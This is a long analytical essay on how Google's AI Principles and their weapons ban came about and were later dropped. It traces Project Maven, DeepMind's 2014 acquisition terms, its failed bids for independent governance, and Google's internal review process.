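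These emails are good evidence of what some managers feared, because they did not expect outsiders to read them. They are much weaker evidence about why Google adopted the principles. In the passages that The Intercept published, the managers discuss how to present the contract and how to control what becomes public, but nobody proposes a rule against weapons work. In 2017, fear for its image led Google to hide Maven, which it kept secret for about five months. The same fear became a reason to leave the project only after employees protested and reporters covered it.

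The wording of the principles fits the business explanation better. Google promised to continue its military work, named military recruitment and veterans' healthcare among the permitted areas, and said it would actively look for more ways to help. On the same day, Greene (2018) assured customers in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* that Google would keep supporting the military with cybersecurity, productivity tools and other cloud services. She was running a business that still wanted Pentagon contracts and hoped to sell most of what she listed.

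Managers had been just as careful a week earlier. According to the organiser's email, Greene said that Google would not pursue "similar" contracts, but nobody had defined which contracts were similar. Several people who knew about the announcement told The Intercept that Google had not committed to giving up other military AI work. Its exit from Maven was not complete either. The Intercept reported that in 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's basic cloud computing service. Walker added that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new supplier.

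The charge of ethics washing goes too far if it means that the episode did Google no harm. Five people told the Center for Public Integrity that Google's withdrawal caused frustration, distress and even anger inside the Pentagon. An internal memo of 28 June warned about 50 defence officials that the department had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative". Some officials called Google unpatriotic. This reaction suggests that pleasing the Pentagon was not the managers' main aim.

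Most of that anger was about Maven, however, and Google had already decided to leave Maven when it published the principles. A pledge may then have let Google limit the damage with both employees and military customers while giving up little more. Employees got a written rule, and military customers could see that Google would still sell them anything the rule didn't forbid. So managers could have given up something valuable on 1 June and still written the principles published on 7 June with future sales in mind.

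Staff protest and concern for reputation are compatible explanations, because employees could change Google's decision without persuading managers that military work was wrong. They only needed to cause enough bad press and loss of researchers to outweigh what Google expected to gain from Maven. The organisers can then fairly claim that Google would not have acted without them, and the critics can fairly claim that managers acted out of self-interest. This is probably close to what happened. A pledge with that origin was fragile, because its value to Google depended on employees continuing to make military contracts damaging to the company.

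### The 2017 draft

Like Google's profile of Jen Gennai, two other documents date work on the principles to 2017, before the petition. Stanford Law School's profile of her gives that year in wording so similar to Google's that both profiles probably come from Google. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) makes the more modest claim that the company "began developing an ethical charter" in 2017 and published the result in 2018, so much of the charter may have been written after the petition.

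These accounts were all given after the fact, and Google has an obvious interest in appearing to have acted from foresight. But a statement from the time gives them some support. When Conger and Cameron broke the story in March 2018, a Google spokesperson told them that the company was continuing to develop "policies and safeguards" for its machine-learning technology. The letter was not yet public, though employees were already arguing about Maven internally.

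On the day Google published the principles, Greene offered an explanation for the early start, writing that Google had seen the need for them "at the start of considering the contract". If so, the Maven bid prompted the work. The bidding had lasted five months by September 2017, so drafting could have begun that spring or summer without staff protest or prompting from DeepMind.

Greene is not an ideal witness, since she admitted the next day that she had given employees the wrong price for the contract. But her claim is somewhat easier to believe because it is slightly embarrassing for Google. It implies that managers saw they needed rules and then signed the contract without them. Her claim is also consistent with the regret she had expressed to employees in April.

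The drafting could have followed the first protests even if it began in 2017. The petition came in 2018, but Kim dates the first objections to September 2017 and says they grew faster in October. The profiles give only the year Gennai's group started work. If it started in November, it may have been responding to those objections.

One possibility is that the 2017 draft already banned weapons. Google would then have taken on Maven, or continued it, despite having drafted the ban. Managers may have thought the two were compatible, since they told employees that Maven was for "non-offensive" uses and that Google would not build weapons. In that case, the protest would have made Google publish the clause. The clause would also seem like less of a sacrifice, since the people who drafted it hadn't expected it to rule out a drone contract.

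Even if the draft had a weapons clause, that would be far from proof of DeepMind's influence, because the clause need not have come from DeepMind's 2014 terms. Greene's division could have asked for it while considering the Maven bid. Jeff Dean, Google's AI chief, had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015. Hassabis and Suleyman signed a similar letter to the United Nations in 2017, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a famous AI researcher whom Bergen listed alongside them.

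The other possibility is that the draft had no weapons clause and Google added the list of prohibited uses because of Maven. The history in the 2021 update suggests this, since it places the charter straight after Google's research on algorithmic fairness. The layout of the 2018 text also suggests it, because the list has its own heading after the seven objectives and comes just before the passage on military work. The layout is only a hint, though, since a single group writing the whole text might have chosen the same one.

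Greene's meeting with employees in April 2018 is better evidence. According to Defense One, she repeated that Google would not build weapons, but she never defined the word or outlined what the principles would contain. If a weapons clause had existed since the previous year, it would have been the most useful thing to mention. She might not have mentioned it because the text was still under review, but it seems more likely that nobody had settled it.

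Kelleher relayed CNBC's observation that Google's promise to "work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications" was less explicit than its previous guidelines on AI. Google reportedly explained that it could not control every use of its technology. CNBC's comparison suggests that Google softened an earlier text, but it doesn't show whether that text mentioned weapons.

The month of any early draft would matter almost as much as its contents. A weapons clause written in June 2017 could have come from the Maven bid, and one written that November could have come from the first objectors. But if Google had drafted one before the Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017, neither the bid nor the objectors could explain it, and DeepMind's 2014 terms would deserve much more attention as its source.

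## What each text forbids and allows

No 2017 draft of Google's principles is public, so the published wording is the best available clue to where the ban on weapons work came from. The relevant texts are the 2014 terms (known only from Hassabis's remarks and other people's accounts), the 2018 principles, the autonomous weapons pledge that DeepMind signed in July 2018, and the principles Google adopted in February 2025.

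| | 2014 terms, as reported | 2018 principles | Autonomous weapons pledge | 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | DeepMind's | All of Google's AI | Anything signatories work on or support | All of Google's AI |
| Weapons | No military use at all | No AI mainly meant to injure people | No lethal autonomous weapons | No specific ban |
| Surveillance | None in some accounts, no "intelligence" use in others | None that violates international norms | No rule | No specific ban |
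| Other military work | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Human control | Not reported | "Appropriate human direction and control" | A person must decide to kill | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| International law and human rights | Not reported | No technology whose purpose breaches their principles | Calls for new laws | A goal of oversight |
| Weighing benefits against risks | Not reported | General aim, and an exception to the ban on overall harm | None | Main test for every project |

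The 2014 terms were the strictest about armies but covered the least technology. They excluded military customers, or at least all military use, whereas the 2018 list excluded particular purposes. Similarly, a chemicals company that refuses to supply armies can't sell them even floor cleaner, but one that refuses only to make poison gas can sell them almost everything else.

### How the 2018 list worked

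In 2018 Google said it would not "design or deploy" AI in four areas. One was weapons, along with any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

The word "principal" allows technology that is mainly used for something else. Armies use lorries to carry shells, but that isn't the main use of lorries, so Google could have sold an army software for driving them. The word "implementation" seems to forbid some uses that "purpose" alone would allow. If Google wrote a program to sort holiday photos and then built it into a missile, the program's original purpose would be harmless but its implementation would not.

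It is less clear whether Google's promise applied if the army built the program into the missile, because the promise covered only what Google itself designed or deployed. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist quoted in Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018), raised this problem within days, asking what responsibility developers keep for such "dual-use" technology after they release it.

Google's seventh objective covers misuse by others, and in it Google promised only to "work to limit" harmful applications. Google said it would consider a technology's main purpose and likely use, how unique it was, the scale of its effects, and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one.

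"Directly facilitate" is the vaguest part of the weapons clause. It clearly covers software that aims a gun and excludes payroll software. It is less clear whether it covers a program that marks vehicles in drone footage if an analyst then checks the marks, an officer orders a strike and a pilot fires. Google never said how many human decisions make a program's contribution indirect. The clause also covers only injury "to people", so it would allow software for shooting down missiles, which would normally injure nobody.

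Below the list, Google added that "we are not developing AI for use in weapons". This described Google's work in June 2018 and was not a promise about later years, although it sounds stricter than the list because it has no exception for technology with another main purpose.

Google ruled out only surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and did not name the norms. They could come from treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy and would probably exclude collecting everyone's messages without suspicion. They could also come from what governments actually do, and since many intercept foreign communications on a large scale, a company could argue that the practice is accepted. In practice Google interpreted the clause itself, and the clause could restrict it a great deal or hardly at all, depending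 on which norms it chose.

The item on "overall harm" was closer to a weighing rule than a ban. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", and with safeguards. If *B* stands for the expected benefits and *R* for the expected harm, the rule is roughly

*B > kR*, with *k* greater than 1.

Google did not give a value for *k* or say whose benefits counted. A cancer-screening program that misses a few tumours would presumably be allowed. The exception applied only to the clause on overall harm, not to those on weapons, surveillance and international law, so Google could not justify a weapon by arguing that it would do more good than harm.

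### The autonomous weapons pledge

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, announced its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) at an AI conference in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. The pledge's web page is dated 6 June, the day before Google published its principles. If the text was already circulating then, DeepMind may have decided to sign before it saw Google's final wording, rather than in response to it.

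Signatories of the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge promise to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. The pledge has no expiry date and no means of enforcement. Signatories present it as a standard they will hold themselves to while there are no international laws against these weapons.

The pledge covers far fewer weapons than Google's list. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) excludes from the pledge the drones of the time, because people controlled them, and systems that only defend against other weapons. An engineer could therefore write aiming software for a piloted drone without breaking the pledge, as long as a person made each decision to kill.

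But the pledge's terms "support" and "trade" cover more kinds of involvement than Google's "design or deploy". A company that knowingly sold components to a maker of autonomous weapons would break the pledge even if it never built or operated the weapons itself.

More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge by the time it was announced, and the total has since reached 5,218 signatures. Conn named Google DeepMind and Hassabis among the signatories. According to Defense One's *Google DeepMind Researchers Join Pledge Not to Work in Lethal AI* (2018), the lab's founders and top researchers also signed.

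Google apparently did not sign as a company, although its subsidiary DeepMind did. "Google DeepMind" in the announcement means the lab, not its parent, and neither account names Google itself as a signatory. Google's Jeff Dean signed as an individual.

### What went and what stayed in 2025

In February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives and the prohibited-uses list in its *AI Principles* with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The revision dropped the specific bans on weapons and surveillance but kept human oversight, international law and human rights, and the requirement that benefits "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks.

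The benefits test became much more important. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes it as "core" to the principles. Two months later, Hassabis told Perrigo that "Nothing's changed about our principles", since the fundamental point had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. His description fits the 2018 list's item on overall harm and the similar test in the first objective, but not the other three items on the list, which covered uses Google had promised to refuse whatever the benefits.

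In 2018 a project had to pass the benefits test and stay outside three forbidden categories. In 2025 it only had to pass the test and meet some general commitments about how Google would work. Dropping the categories could allow new projects but could not rule out any that Google allowed before.

The 2025 text still mentions international law and human rights, but Google's commitment to them is much weaker. In 2018, Google promised not to build technology whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of both. In 2025, it promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with those principles, and also with "user goals" and social responsibility. It didn't rank these aims, so it is unclear which would take priority if the user were an army whose goals conflicted with human rights.

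The blog post by Hassabis and Manyika was firmer than the principles, since in it Google said its work would "stay consistent with" international law and human rights. The post also kept a distinction that the new principles omit, between custom work and general-purpose technology.

*Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless" and the old commitment "clear and bold". The first judgement is a little harsh but broadly right. The second is too generous a description of the surveillance clause, which was never clear.

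Data Center Dynamics wrote that the new wording created a loophole for overt military uses, and the American privacy group EPIC made a similar complaint in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025). They are right that the text now permits weapons work, but "loophole" is an odd word because the text no longer contains a ban to get around.

The change to human oversight was smaller. "Direction and control" suggests that people decide what a system does, while "oversight" could mean that they watch it and step in when something goes wrong. But both versions include the word "appropriate", so Google decides how much human involvement is enough.

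Google still has separate policies that prohibit some uses of its products. The 2025 post gives illegal use as its example, but a ban on illegal use would not further constrain a customer whose contract already limits it to lawful purposes.

A version of the 2018 principles on Google's website ended the list by saying that it "may evolve" as the company gained experience. Readers could reasonably have expected Google to revise the list, perhaps even lengthen it, but they had little reason to expect Google to remove it completely.

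### Four cases

The table below compares the texts on four cases. These resemble work that Google later took on or competed for, except the drone footage case, which resembles work it had already done for Project Maven. The answers for the 2014 terms assume that the work uses DeepMind's technology. "Open" means that the answer depends on facts or judgements that the text doesn't settle.

| Case | 2014 terms, as reported | 2018 principles | Autonomous weapons pledge | 2025 principles |
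|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling objects in drone footage | Forbidden | Open | Allowed | Open |
| Cloud services for a defence ministry | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Software to steer armed drone swarms | Forbidden | Forbidden | Open | Open |
| A model supplied to an army for any lawful use | Forbidden | Open | Open | Open |

Under the 2018 principles, whether Google may provide software that labels drone footage depends on how the labels are used. If soldiers use them to find survivors after an earthquake, the principles clearly allow it. If soldiers use them to choose people to attack, the software may "directly facilitate injury", although Google could reply that analysts and commanders make the decisions. The surveillance clause doesn't help much, because governments disagree about which military surveillance is acceptable.

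The pledge allows the work as long as people select the targets, but would forbid it if the labels went straight to a weapon that chose and attacked targets by itself. Under the 2025 principles, Google only weighs benefits against risks, and it can count better information for soldiers as a benefit.

**Cloud services.** The 2014 terms would stop a defence ministry from using DeepMind's models through Google Cloud, but not from renting ordinary storage. Google's 2018 text would allow both in most cases, because it expressly permitted work with the military and a general computing service is not mainly a means of injuring people. It would forbid Google from building a targeting system for the ministry, even if the system ran on Google's cloud. The pledge applies only if the ministry uses the service for autonomous weapons and Google's help amounts to "support".

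**Drone swarms** are the only one of the four that the 2018 principles clearly forbid. An armed drone is a weapon, and software that moves it into firing position directly facilitates injury. The "implementation" wording was presumably meant to rule out an argument Google might make, that steering is just navigation.

The pledge is more permissive about drone swarms. It allows a swarm if an operator chooses each target and the software only flies the drones, because no machine makes the decision to kill. If the operator gives the swarm an area and the software picks the people to attack, the pledge forbids it. Google's 2025 text requires appropriate oversight but not a human decision about each target.

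The 2018 list was poorly suited to a general-purpose language model that customers may put to any lawful use. It mostly judged a technology by its purpose, and such a model has no single purpose. An army could use the same model to translate manuals and to rank targets, and Google could truthfully say that injuring people was not the model's main purpose.

The seventh objective gives Google the stronger reason to refuse a contract, because Google could hardly work to limit harmful uses if the contract gave it no power to do so. A customer's promise to use a model lawfully may also refer to the customer's own national law, which can permit violations of international human rights principles.

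The pledge's scope depends on how broadly one reads "support". Someone who supplies a model without knowing how the army will use it is less involved than someone who writes targeting code, but is still helping if the army builds an autonomous weapon with it. The main difficulty with the 2025 principles is practical, because Google has to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks of uses it may never learn about. The text doesn't require Google to find out about those uses first.

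Restoring the 2018 list might therefore not have stopped Google from supplying a general-purpose model to an army, but it would have made developing technology specifically for weapons much harder to justify.

### Inheritance, dilution or independent origin

Straightforward inheritance does not fit the text, because extending DeepMind's rule to the whole company would have ended all of Google's military work.

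Google might still have started from the 2014 terms and weakened them, since the 2018 version is narrower on both weapons and spying. But the 2018 version could equally be a weakened form of the staff petition. The reported 2014 terms also have no clause like the one on international law and human rights, so at least part of the list probably came from somewhere else.

DeepMind's own later rules seem at first to be better evidence of inheritance. In *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) described the lab's Operating Principles, which they said had guided its decisions "since DeepMind was founded". The list of things DeepMind would not pursue has the same four items as Google's, in the same order and with much of the same wording. If DeepMind had that list before 2018, Google probably copied it.

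DeepMind more likely copied Google. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues also said that the lab kept refining its principles and that they were consistent with Google's. An older DeepMind page, *Safety and Ethics*, cited the public pledges the lab had signed against lethal autonomous weapons as its example of a use the lab ruled out. A broader ban on weapons would have been the more natural example if the lab had already had one.

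The 2022 list also ruled out weapons but not military work in general, so DeepMind's published rule was by then closer to Google's than to the 2014 terms. DeepMind may have kept a stricter private agreement, but it did not present one as part of its principles. On its current *Responsibility & Safety* page, Google DeepMind says it is guided by "our AI Principles", presumably Google's.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that DeepMind had contributed to AI standards, including "those developed by Google". They did not say which standards or what the lab contributed, and they listed Google's alongside those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The claim makes it somewhat more likely that people from DeepMind commented on the 2018 principles, but it doesn't suggest that they supplied the ban on weapons.

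The wording alone makes it seem slightly more likely that Google wrote the list independently than that it diluted the 2014 terms. The protest explains which subjects the list covers, and Google's wish to keep military customers explains why the list is narrow. A drafter might still have had DeepMind's contract in mind, and the final text would probably look much the same either way.

DeepMind's signature on the autonomous weapons pledge is weak evidence that the lab was stricter than Google. It shows that DeepMind, as an organisation, was willing to make a public promise that Google apparently was not. The promise not to "support" the trade or use of such weapons might have created difficulties for Google Cloud, which could explain why Google did not sign. But Google had already ruled out designing weapons meant to injure people, autonomous or not, so DeepMind's promise on design was narrower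 than Google's.

Hassabis and Suleyman had also signed the 2017 letter to the United Nations, so they didn't need to disagree with Google's principles to sign the July 2018 pledge. Dean, who worked for Google rather than DeepMind, signed it as well. The clearest difference at the time may therefore have been between what leading AI researchers would promise and what Google would promise as a company, more than between DeepMind and Google.

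## How much power DeepMind had inside Google

Even if DeepMind's leaders wanted a company-wide ban on weapons work, they may have had no way to get one. Google owned the lab outright and covered its losses, and Google Cloud, which had the military customers, did not report to anyone at DeepMind. The founders would have needed to offer Google's executives something they wanted badly enough to accept a company-wide rule in return. Defending that rule later would have required a vote, a veto or a credible threat to leave.

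The best evidence of DeepMind's power inside Google is that its leaders negotiated for years over the lab's independence. They kept Google talking until 2021, which an unimportant subsidiary could hardly have done, but they never got the independence they wanted.

### An ethics board that met once

The ethics board that Google promised in 2014 held its only meeting in August 2015. Three months later, Hassabis still said at the British Museum that one reason for selling DeepMind to Google was that Google liked the idea of an ethics committee, though he may not have known then that the board wouldn't meet again.

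The companies did not publish the board members' names. According to Nature World News (2016), when someone asked Suleyman what gave Google the right to choose the members without oversight, he replied that he had said exactly the same thing to Larry Page. His answer suggests that the founders had not secured control over appointments when they sold the lab. Without that control, even a board with strong powers might have done whatever Google wanted.

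Suleyman also said that the board would concentrate on fully general learning systems, and that the risks it was originally meant to deal with were decades away. This fits the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, the contract that Hodson described in 2019, under which the board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology once it existed. Senior barristers in London drew up the contract. A second source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board.

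A board like that could have solid legal powers but no reason to meet until those powers take effect.

It is also unclear who would decide that AGI had arrived. If Google's executives could say that a model fell short, the board might never gain any authority. In August 2026 Hassabis told staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand", so the board, if it still existed, should have been preparing for work. Neither he nor Pichai mentioned a board in the memos they published that day.

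### Project Mario

The founders later sought a much stronger arrangement, in negotiations that DeepMind called Project Mario. The plan was for a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Mallaby tells the story in *The Infinity Machine*, and the magazine Colossus published an excerpt in March 2026.

If a simple majority decided, neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could have won a vote without two of the independents. Suppose each independent sides with DeepMind with probability *q*, and that they make up their minds separately. DeepMind then wins a disputed vote with probability

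*3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³*.

DeepMind wins half the time when *q* is 0.5, about 78% of the time when *q* is 0.7, and about 22% of the time when *q* is 0.3. Whoever chose the independents would therefore largely control the board, which is the problem Suleyman had raised with Page. Still, a 50% chance of winning would have been far better than what a wholly owned subsidiary normally gets, since its owner can win every dispute.

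The talks produced a term sheet in 2016. A term sheet summarizes what the parties have agreed before lawyers write the full contract, and most of its terms usually aren't binding. Pichai, who ran Google, resisted the plan. Google's products were the obvious place to use DeepMind's research, so he had more to lose than Page if the lab could refuse to supply it.

DeepMind had at least one other possible source of money, because Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, offered it $1 billion. That was more than Google had paid for the company. But DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, or very roughly $365 million, so Hoffman's money would have covered less than three years of losses at that rate. If the lab had left Google, it would also have lost its income from other Alphabet companies and perhaps its cheap access to their computers. The offer made a threat to leave more believable, but probably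 not believable enough to make Google give in.

In early 2018 the two sides reached an agreement that included $15 billion over ten years. That averages $1.5 billion a year, about four times DeepMind's 2017 loss. The agreement collapsed that April.

Mallaby's account relies heavily on Hassabis, but it describes a negotiation that Hassabis lost, so the main events are fairly credible. The motives given for them deserve more caution.

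The agreement collapsed in the same month that employees were signing the petition against Project Maven and Greene was telling them that Google was drafting ethical principles. It seems unlikely that DeepMind's leaders could impose a rule on all of Google while failing to get the governance they wanted for their own lab. They might have had more success with the principles because a written pledge required Google to give up much less than an independent board would have. Google may even have been more willing to listen to them about weapons after disappointing them about the board, although no published account reports such a trade.

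The two outcomes were at least consistent. Google failed to agree on a board where outsiders could outvote its executives, then in June 2018 accepted written principles that gave outsiders no vote.

Project Mario also suggests that the founders cared most about who would control DeepMind's future technology. They spent years of effort and goodwill on that question, which a ban on Google's weapons work would not have settled. If the project had succeeded, it might even have reduced their influence over the rest of Google. A semi-independent DeepMind could have refused to let the Pentagon use its models, but it would have had little say over a drone contract that used Google's own software.

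### From independence to the merger

The failed 2021 bid for autonomy that TIME described was the end of the long negotiation. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) summarised Parmy Olson's report in The Wall Street Journal. DeepMind told its staff in late April that the talks were over. The founders had suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they were researching. Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had put into the lab.

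That reply shows how DeepMind's dependence had grown. Its losses reached £477 million in 2019 (about $660 million, by The Verge's conversion). At that rate, Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted about a year and a half. In response to the story, DeepMind said that it still had "operational autonomy and Alphabet’s full support". This may have been true of its research, but operational autonomy means deciding what to work on and how, not who Google may sell the results to.

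The founders' threat to leave was also weaker than it looked from outside. As their earn-out date approached in 2019, Hodson reported, citing a source close to the company, that Alphabet had pushed it back by two years. If that is right, resigning in protest would have been expensive for them until about 2021. By then they had lost their most sympathetic superior, Page, who handed Alphabet in December 2019 to Pichai, who already ran Google and had resisted Project Mario.

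DeepMind kept control over some of its own decisions. According to Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, the lab's Institutional Review Committee oversaw its human rights policy and played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Such a committee can delay a scientific release or attach conditions to it, but it has much less to decide once the technology is part of a product that another division sells.

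The 2023 merger with Google Brain further reduced the lab's independence, but it made Hassabis more powerful. Before the merger, he ran a fairly separate laboratory that most Google products did not depend on. Afterwards, he ran the unit that built nearly all of Google's large models, so a refusal from him would have affected the whole company.

After 2018, DeepMind's leaders lost some of their freedom to keep their technology to themselves but gained authority over Google's other AI work, where they had previously had little. DeepMind therefore did not steadily lose power. When Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, Hassabis was in a much better position to defend a company-wide rule than he had been when Google adopted the pledge, but he co-signed the announcement.

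The researchers gained nothing comparable. One DeepMind employee told TIME in April 2024 that the lab might have been unhappy to work on military contracts in the past, but added, "I do think this isn’t really our decision any more." This is one person's opinion, but it fits what happened to the staff letter the following month.

When Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the lab in August 2026, he became chief scientist of Alphabet. Pichai described his remaining role in the lab as advising on models and research. Hassabis wrote that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, "as they have been for a while", which suggests that some of his authority had already passed to them. An engineer told Nolan that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis.

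Three engineers told Nolan that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. They thought the lab also lost some independence by no longer having its own chief executive. Google disputed this, and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Both descriptions could be accurate, because Kavukcuoglu could choose research projects freely while Pichai decides everything that affects customers. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) noted that the change followed growing pushback from DeepMind's employees. Jeff Dean, who some of them had hoped would resist military work, announced his departure the same day.

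Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some people inside Google worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models. The move may have given the team more influence over company policy, but it left DeepMind with fewer people of its own who could object to how its models were used.

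### Did the AI Principles replace the board?

TIME reported that the ethics board "was soon replaced" by the AI Principles. If so, Google ended DeepMind's own safeguard in 2018 and put the lab under a weaker rule that allowed most military work, rather than extending DeepMind's protection to the whole company.

The word "soon" in this claim fits the dates only loosely, because almost three years passed between the board's meeting and the principles. Hodson, writing nine months after Google published the principles, described the board as if it still existed and still had legal control over future AGI. TIME may have been describing what the board did, which was almost nothing, while Hodson's source described what the contract said. The board could have been idle since 2015 and still have existed on paper in 2019.

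The board also differed from the principles in that it was a group of people who could in theory refuse a request, while the principles are a text that somebody has to apply. After 2018 Google built a review system for this, with three main groups. According to 9to5Google, a responsible innovation team made the first assessments, senior experts from across Alphabet gave advice, and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases. Google did not publicly name the members. In its summary of the process, Google said that the council decided cases that might affect several products, and that its decisions could become precedents.

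That council is a more plausible replacement for the ethics board than the principles are. When the independence talks ended in 2021, Olson reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work. She identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board and probably the council at the top of the review system. TIME's account is therefore roughly right about the result, but the transfer of authority does not seem to have been complete until 2021.

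How much power DeepMind lost depends on what the old board controlled. TIME wrote that the lab's leaders hoped the board would govern how their technology was used. If the board had that power and worked as intended, it could have refused a military customer in 2018, and replacing it with Google's executives removed an important check. On Hodson's account, the board controlled only AGI. If so, the principles took nothing away from it in 2018, because AGI did not exist, and any loss came later, if Google's council also took over decisions about AGI.

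Google could have dissolved the board without cancelling the reported promise about military use. But if only the board could have enforced that promise, its survival then depended on the goodwill of the people it was meant to restrain.

What happened to DeepMind's health division makes TIME's account more believable. In 2016 DeepMind set up an Independent Review Panel to watch over its work with British hospitals, and Suleyman wrote that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced that the division would join its new Google Health unit. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. It told Hodson that no contracts had yet moved to Google, and that none would without the hospitals' consent.

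In April 2019, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Google was dissolving the panel, shortly after cancelling a new external advisory council on AI. The panel was designed for one lab's work in Britain and may not have suited a global health business. Even so, DeepMind lost a safeguard of its own when Google absorbed the part of the lab that the panel covered.

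The panel was never especially strong. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he feared it was window-dressing, according to several people familiar with the event. When he asked for the powers that non-executive directors have, Suleyman reportedly scoffed, though DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended it as unusually open because its members could speak freely. Bracken's complaint weakens the case for blaming Google alone, because DeepMind had itself declined to give outsiders binding powers while asking Google to accept them.

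### A seat at the table

Hassabis eventually concluded that formal structures were the wrong thing to fight for. He told Mallaby that he had first wanted "trustless" safety measures, which would work whether or not anybody was trustworthy. He later decided to focus on building trust with Google's leaders, so that he could help make decisions when safety issues came up.

Hassabis's argument has some force. Formal agreements had given him a board that met once and a $15 billion deal that fell apart. Executives can find a way around a contract if they see it as an obstacle, but they may listen to a colleague whose work they need. Such a colleague can also respond to problems that nobody foresaw when the contract was written. However, Hassabis reached this view after losing the argument for independence, and he may have come to favor it because it was the only option he had left.

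To support his view, he would have to point to a decision that Google made differently because he was there, preferably one that cost it money. Google might have delayed a model, turned away a customer or added a binding limit to a contract. He may know of such cases and be unable to discuss them, but outsiders have no reason to assume that they exist. Outsiders would also need grounds for thinking that an independent board would have done worse.

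Alex Turner, the researcher who resigned over the 2026 Pentagon contract, argued that the contract was a clear test of whether Hassabis's seat at the table was effective, and that it was not. He said Hassabis had been at the table for every disputed contract, yet the classified deal contained no binding concession to the employees who objected. Turner accepted that Hassabis might have prevented something worse, but thought Google's terms were already close to the worst he could imagine. He concluded that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve, and eventually laws.

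Turner gives strong evidence against the claim that Hassabis's presence protected the weapons pledge. The evidence is weaker as a measure of Hassabis's power, because nobody outside Google knows whether he tried to change the contract. If he argued for binding limits and lost, his seat gave him little influence over this subject. If he supported the deal, the seat may have given him considerable power, and the employees were wrong to expect him to use it for them.

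Turner would also have to show that a formal structure could have done better. DeepMind's history gives reason for doubt, since the ethics board went idle and the health panel disappeared. He can fairly answer that Google was able to let both lapse, and that he is asking for bodies it could not remove. Project Mario might have created one. Its failure shows how hard such a structure is to obtain, but is little evidence of how well it would have worked.

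A board of nine would still have needed people willing to object. If it had existed in 2026, with power over who could use DeepMind's models, the three Alphabet members would have needed only two more votes to approve the Pentagon contract, and DeepMind's own members could have supplied them. The board's advantage is that the independent members would have had to see the contract and vote on it before Google signed, a chance most of DeepMind's staff didn't have. Turner learned of the deal late at night from a group chat, because Google never announced it internally.

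## How the pledges worked from 2018 to 2024

Google's own employees and executives decided whether a project broke the 2018 principles. They held back some products and narrowed others, so the rules had an effect. But Google had much less control over customers who rented general cloud services and built their own applications, and by 2024 DeepMind's models were reaching military customers this way.

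### The review process

Any Google employee could ask for a review of a product, research paper or deal. A central team also searched planned projects for risky ones. According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), reviewers compared each project with the principles and with past cases, consulted specialists and suggested changes. The central team then decided how to proceed or passed the case to the council of senior executives, which could order major changes or stop the project.

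The central team, called Responsible Innovation, started with about six full-time employees. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* lists user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers among the team's members, some of them part-time. Senior product, research and business executives served on the council in rotation.

Google Cloud also had two committees of its own. One reviewed AI products in development. The other reviewed deals for custom AI and consisted of four senior executives, who all had to agree, as Google explained in its 2021 update. If each of them would approve a borderline deal nine times in ten, and they decided independently, the deal would pass with probability

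*0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66*.

That test is fairly demanding, even if real colleagues tend to influence one another. But the committee handled only custom work "beyond our generally available products", so a defence ministry that rented a standard model and adapted it without Google's help would apparently not have needed the committee's approval.

By December 2018 Google had carried out more than 100 reviews. It said most projects complied, and that it had changed some and held back a small number, but it gave no figure for each group. The 2019 and 2020 reports both put the year's total at "hundreds". Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500 reviews that year, mostly for generative AI and over twice as many as the year before. These totals don't show how strict the reviewers were.

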